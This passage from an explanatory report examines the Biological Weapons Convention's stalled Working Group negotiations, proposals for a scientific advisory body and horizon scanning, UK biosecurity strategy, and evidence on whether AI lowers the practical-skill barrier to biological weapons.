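Klein and colleagues also blame short diplomatic postings, which deprive delegations of technical expertise and unwritten practical knowledge. Most delegates stay for three or four years. The Group lost its first chair, Flávio Damico, in 2024 when he became Brazil's ambassador to Ecuador. Before the 2022 conference, several organisations had worked to familiarise diplomats with scientific advice, but CBW Events estimated that by February 2026 perhaps only a handful of those diplomats were still attending. Speeches by some of their replacements showed that they lacked this familiarity.

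The workshop report also correctly predicted competition for skilled negotiators. It cited talks on a pandemic agreement and on amendments to the International Health Regulations, the rules under which countries report and respond to outbreaks. Governments have since adopted both, but they are still negotiating an annex on sharing pathogens and the vaccines that result, and hope to finish it by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Small delegations have the most trouble keeping up. When Meyer divided the August session into parallel groups, some countries could not follow them all because they had only one person in Geneva.

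Klein and colleagues say that weak political will and a lack of resources also limit the treaty. The sums are small by government standards. Mackby and Katakam report that almost two-thirds of the members paid less than $1,000 each for the BWC in 2021. The first set of new measures would cost two to three times the current budget. CBW Events advised delegations to warn their finance ministries early, because many governments refuse to increase spending on international bodies.

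According to the report, Brexit, the pandemic, economic trouble and a series of short-lived governments also diverted attention and money in Britain. The country had three prime ministers in 2022 alone. These problems may explain why British policy lacked continuity, but not the deadlock in Geneva, where Britain was among the governments trying to move the mechanisms forward.

These problems slow negotiations and make compromise harder. But the December 2024 collapse happened because one government objected to a well-supported proposal, not because of these problems.

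### The case for consensus, and the possibility of a vote

Several delegations argue that international cooperation depends on consensus, and there is a practical reason to agree with them. The BWC cannot force a government to carry out a decision, so a state that lost a vote might ignore the result. Consensus also protects both sides of the trade dispute. Without it, developing countries could outvote Western states on export controls, but Western states would be unlikely to change their laws in response.

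The United States has benefited from this protection. After it rejected the verification protocol in 2001, some delegations wanted to continue without the United States, but the talks stopped because they required consensus. The 2002 plan for new meetings again required consensus for any result, according to the Arms Control Association.

For most BWC meetings, consensus is closer to a custom than the "consensus rule" Klein and colleagues describe. CBW Events notes that the rules of procedure allow votes, although holding one would be unprecedented under the treaty. Governments are reluctant to start voting because they could be in the minority next time. The Working Group has less freedom because paragraph 16 expressly requires consensus for its report.

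After Russia's objection in 2024, Britain, speaking also for the United States, said that a Special Conference would take place if a majority of members asked for one. France prepared a declaration for members to sign, but no conference followed. By past practice, a conference would still have needed consensus to reach a result.

A vote might be enough to create a scientific advisory body, which can do useful work without every government's support. Voting would be a poor way to create a verification system, because the states that others most wanted to inspect could refuse to take part. Some individual delegates have instead discussed moving work to another forum. CBW Events suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which could cover investigations of alleged use and related scientific advice. But the Protocol lacks the promise of cooperation that poorer members value in Article X of the Convention.

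### The final session

On his last working day in Geneva, in August 2026, Bencini told the Group he was still optimistic about an agreement in December. He also warned that without one the whole process could implode and leave members where they had been in 2021.

The Group's tenth and last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, with Meyer still chairing, and runs until 11 December. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026) reported that day that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had urged delegates in a video message to strengthen controls on biological weapons. The Meeting of States Parties follows from 14 to 16 December and has to set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027; states parties agreed on dates even at the minimal meetings of recent years.

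If the Group adopts its report, the review conference must still approve the recommendations, and delegations could reopen the text there. Meyer has asked the Group to look for measures that could take effect immediately, so that states do not spend another five years preparing them for the following conference in 2032. CBW Events doubts that many governments would pay for four more years of talks if the Group fails.

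## How do Hobson and colleagues propose to keep up with new biotechnology?

The BWC's ban covers weapons that nobody has invented yet, but governments still need to know what new science makes possible to recognise a weapons programme and decide what to regulate at home. In their 2022 evidence to the Cabinet Office, Hobson and colleagues write that biotechnology is advancing rapidly under international rules that are decades old. They quote a 2015 handbook, *Preventing Biological Threats*, which reports concerns that the treaty's scientific reviews are neither frequent nor comprehensive enough to inform states properly.

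That criticism was second-hand and already seven years old. How often states discussed new science was arguably the smaller problem, because they have done so regularly between review conferences since 2011, according to The Trench's *‘Within the next 5 to 10 years, it would probably be possible…’*. But the treaty has no standing group of scientists to study a question between meetings and report back.

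### A scientific advisory body for the treaty

The Working Group has been negotiating such a body since 2023. Revill (2023), in *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the BWC*, sets out three designs: a body with limited membership, one open to every state, and a hybrid of the two. A small committee can study a subject in depth, but most governments would have nobody on it and might distrust its conclusions. An open body avoids that problem, but with up to 189 experts it would struggle to produce a detailed report.

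Delegations have been working on the hybrid. The InterAcademy Partnership (2024), a network of science academies, ran a simulation of it, which included a three-day meeting of the smaller group in Trieste.

The BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft describes the design, though delegates have since changed parts of it. Each state could nominate one expert to a Review Group, which would meet for four days a year and write a broad review of the topics states assigned. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would then study the same topics in two three-day meetings and make recommendations. States could also set up a temporary group of up to 15 people, including outsiders, to address a narrow technical question.

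If states asked in December about protein-design software, the Review Group would meet within 90 days, the Committee would meet twice later in the year, and states would receive the advice the following December. A temporary group might work faster, but under the October draft it could start only if no government objected and someone had provided the money.

The experts would serve as individuals, disclose conflicts of interest and record minority views. They would have no power to make policy. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, cites the chemical weapons organisation's Scientific Advisory Board as a precedent, since its 25 members also serve as individuals. Speakers at a UNIDIR event in August said openly recording a disagreement can be more useful than forcing a consensus.

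Governments would still have considerable control. They would nominate the experts, and under the October draft the review conference would choose the broad themes by consensus, so a single state could block a theme. The International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) recommends setting topics flexibly and having advice draw on the experts' own initiative. One practical reason, given by Richard Guthrie in CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026), is that the wording of a question can strongly influence the answer, and the experts may know something important that the diplomats did not think to ask about.

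According to CBW Events, delegates agreed in August 2026 that the Review Group would report to states every year and compile its work for each review conference. They had not decided what should happen to an expert who hides a conflict of interest. The October draft would also add three staff to the ISU, which has only four regular posts.

### Scans at the treaty's margins

Several people at the 2023 workshop said that diplomats and civil servants cannot keep up with the technology. Klein and colleagues accept the need for an official review but note that creating one is politically hard. They suggest that there "may be scope" for horizon scans, in which experts identify and rank emerging developments, at the margins of the BWC or outside it. The results would reach governments informally, and civil society could take the lead.

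Speed is the obvious advantage, because academics can start a scan without the consent of 189 governments. They can also choose a subject that some of those governments would rather avoid. In August 2026, for instance, Panama, Peru and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held a lunchtime briefing on mirror biology, according to UNODA's programme for the session. Mirror biology concerns molecules, and perhaps one day whole organisms, that are mirror images of those in known life. The briefing let diplomats hear about the field before the treaty had a formal body to examine it.

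But nobody has to act on an informal scan, or even read it. A government that dislikes the findings can dismiss them as the opinion of a few Western academics, which is harder when its own expert helped write the review. Informal scans therefore seem better for noticing a development early than for settling a dispute about what it means. The two approaches are compatible, and the October 2025 draft encourages states to make voluntary use of horizon scanning.

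### How a horizon scan works

Hobson and colleagues recommend methods based on a procedure called IDEA, short for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Researchers developed it to get better judgements from groups of experts, who can be overconfident and tend to defer to senior colleagues. Applied to a horizon scan, it works roughly as follows:

1. **Investigate.** Each participant looks into possible developments alone and privately scores them, for example on how new, plausible and important they are.
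2. **Discuss.** The organisers show everyone the scores without names. Participants compare their evidence and find out whether they understood the question in the same way.
3. **Estimate.** Each participant scores the developments again in private, so nobody has to change their mind, or refuse to, in front of the others.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second scores into a ranking.

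In their 2022 evidence, Hobson and colleagues say that their two Cambridge groups, CSER and BioRISC, had run 26 horizon scans by then. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) reports one in which 38 participants chose 20 issues. These ranged from crops for a changing climate to the malicious use of chemicals that act on the brain.

A related exercise produced research questions instead of forecasts. Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues (2021) describe in *80 questions for UK biological security* how 41 experts, who consulted 168 others, compiled a list of 450 questions. The experts voted on them, and 35 people then rewrote the list and cut it to 80 at a one-day workshop. The final questions ranged from invasive species to the misuse of biological materials. People at the 2023 workshop were keen to repeat the exercise.

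These methods are cheap and quick, and they help governments decide where to look. They do not measure how likely a danger is, and the ranking depends heavily on who takes part. Hobson and colleagues therefore recommend a diverse group. They also suggest adding a "red team", whose members think like an adversary, to widen the range of scenarios.

### A coordinating body for Britain

Hobson and colleagues want a national coordinating body for biological security, so that somebody in government receives this information and acts on it. Hobson and Edwards had proposed a similar body for technology in general. The biological security body would begin with three jobs: developing ways to assess the security risks of research projects from start to finish, involving academics and civil society in policy, and improving biosecurity education.

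They suggest five parts, mainly to start a discussion:

- a steering committee, which would choose priorities and set up working groups
- an administrative office, which would run the body and publish its reports
- a strategy group of senior stakeholders and experts, which would develop policy options and might later monitor how the government carried them out
- working groups on particular technologies or foreign policy questions
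- an outreach office for education, industry and research

Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy had recommended something similar in its inquiry into biosecurity, which began in 2020: a "dedicated national centre for biosecurity" that would bring together expertise from across government. Hobson and colleagues say the recommendation concentrated on laboratory safety standards, disease surveillance and the government's national risk assessment. The government did not accept it. Hobson and colleagues kept the idea of a central body but gave more weight to people outside government, the continuous assessment of new technology, and education.

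Their version would probably be better at spotting unfamiliar developments, because many of the people who understand them work in universities and companies. Whether the body could make a ministry act is less clear. The submission doesn't specify where the body would sit, what its budget would be, or what legal powers it would have. Hobson and colleagues also had an interest in the proposal, as academics asking for academics to have a larger role, and they offered to carry out the preparatory review themselves.

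### Scientists, companies and amateurs

Hobson and colleagues argue for education because they believe many life scientists do not realise that others could misuse their work. They quote a draft World Health Organization framework that calls this lack of awareness "chronic and fundamental", and concede that no large systematic survey supports the claim, though many smaller projects do. They want active learning, in which students work through problems instead of listening to a lecture on the rules. Britain and Canada had already paid for teaching materials and translations for use overseas, but Hobson and colleagues think that training the many thousands of life scientists in Britain alone would cost far more than anyone had planned to spend.

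Klein and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of knowledge is only part of the problem. Most life scientists do not see the BWC as relevant to them, and universities do not necessarily reward them for helping with policy. Some may stay away because taking part could look like an admission that their research is dangerous. A course can explain the treaty to these scientists but does not give them time or professional credit for working on it.

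Hobson and colleagues see companies as an important place for oversight and regulation because they sell services, such as made-to-order DNA, that customers can use from a distance. They suggest that Britain's Industrial Biotechnology Innovation Centre could teach its members about biosecurity, including export controls, and give them a way to join national discussions. The workshop report describes industry involvement in the BWC as rare but growing. UNIDIR held a session with speakers from the biotechnology industry in August 2026. At another UNIDIR event that week, speakers presented a free tool that helps DNA suppliers check orders for risky sequences.

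Hobson and colleagues view amateur biologists more favourably than many security specialists do. "DIY biology" is work done outside the usual academic and industrial laboratories. In response to the common assumption that it is insecure, they argue that amateurs have thought creatively about good practice, and they praise a safety and security manual that some amateurs had published. Registration with the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, appeared to be amateur groups' only formal contact with British policy. But the manual is voluntary, so it is mainly evidence about the people who chose to write it, and the submission offers little evidence about amateurs who ignore such advice.

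### What the government did

Britain's first Biological Security Strategy, in 2018, brought together the work of different departments on natural disease, accidents and deliberate attacks. Workshop participants broadly liked its aims but complained that it had no coordinating body and no detailed plan for carrying it out or paying for it. They disagreed about how much detail such a document should contain. For example, drug-resistant infection was described in the strategy as a serious threat, but the government had a separate five-year plan for it. Participants could not tell whether the strategy was meant to organise the other plans or add something new.

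The government answered some of these complaints in the *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023). It promised a coordination unit in the Cabinet Office and a dedicated minister who would report regularly to Parliament, and it published a plan with short-, medium- and long-term commitments. It also promised a "Biothreats Radar", which would combine assessments from expert committees and other sources for officials across government. Every year, officials would forecast how longer-term trends might affect biological security and publish a redacted version of the forecast where possible.

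This gave Hobson and colleagues the focal point they had asked for, though it was more governmental than the one they had designed. Outside experts would help check the Radar, and a new Leadership Council would bring in the life sciences and biotechnology sectors. The summary of commitments includes a public information campaign and the promotion of responsible innovation, but nothing like their standing working groups and no programme to teach biosecurity to scientists. There is little reason to credit the 2022 submission with the changes, since the parliamentary committee and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had also called for stronger central leadership.

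The government has since acted on parts of the plan. In October 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology issued voluntary guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA, and in autumn 2025 the government held a large national pandemic exercise called Pegasus. Both help with preparedness, but it is hard to tell from them whether the new structure has given outside experts regular influence.

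Klein and colleagues had doubts about that influence even before the strategy came out. Calls for evidence are public, but officials talk informally mostly with people they already know. Government documents often give no contact details, so even inviting the right official to a workshop can depend on a personal connection. They warn that a small group of "usual suspects" could end up shaping policy. The same could happen with horizon scans if the organisers invite mainly their own colleagues, and an anonymous vote would not add the views of people who were never invited.

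### AI and laboratory skill

AI now gets more attention than any other emerging technology in discussions of biological weapons. In an article for Cambridge's engineering biology website, Hobson's co-author Lalitha Sundaram argues that under its general purpose criterion, the BWC plainly covers a weapon made with the help of AI.

Sundaram is cautious about how much AI would help someone make such a weapon. Written instructions are unlikely to be enough, because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Sundaram cites a March 2025 report by the US National Academies, which found that AI could help design biological molecules, including toxins, but that the tools of the time could not create or modify whole pathogens. The National Academies also found that better design software does not necessarily make the physical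 work easier. Sundaram warns that automation and AI-assisted training could reduce the need for practical skill.

The finding about design quickly became outdated. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some worked. Ambassador Meyer, the Working Group's chair, mentioned reports of AI-designed viruses when he opened the August 2026 session. The Arc and Stanford viruses do not infect people. Skilled scientists built and tested them, so the result does not contradict Sundaram's point about practical skill.

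*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tests that point more directly. In this randomised trial, 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI chatbots and others with only the internet. Those with AI were not significantly more likely to complete the whole series, though they did somewhat better on several individual tasks. This supports Sundaram, but the trial used chatbots from mid-2025, and much more capable models have come out since.

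By August 2026, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance was telling diplomats that the most advanced AI was "beginning to lower the tacit-knowledge and planning barriers" to misuse. The quotation is from the organiser's summary of a briefing with speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It is not a measurement, but it fits the direction of change that Sundaram expected. A lack of practical skill probably still stops many people, but that barrier may be weaker now than it was in the 2025 trial.

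### Hobson on disruption and security

Hobson is sceptical about "disruptive technologies". In his interview for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, he expects new technologies to play a significant role in the coming decades but doubts that they will radically transform society, a view at odds with most talk of an AI revolution in biology. He is describing technology in general and does not mention the BWC, so this is not a forecast about biological weapons.

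In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) discuss the measures governments might take against extreme risks. They are responding to the political scientist Nathan Sears, who proposed treating humanity's survival as a security goal, much as states treat their own survival. Hobson and Corry welcome the attempt to think this through but worry that when leaders declare something a threat to survival, they can justify emergency powers that people would not normally accept. Threats are usually direct and close, but risks may be distant and uncertain, so a policy of guarding against every risk could justify almost unlimited controls. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they say leads to surveillance of the whole planet.

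They also ask who would speak for humanity. Powerful states have used the language of humanity and civilisation to excuse violence before, and Hobson and Corry fear that a "global security elite" could present its own interests as everyone's. They warn about how governments justify controls on biology, but leave open what a fairer form of security would look like. This article is not about the BWC either, and it does not assess inspections, DNA screening or any other particular control.
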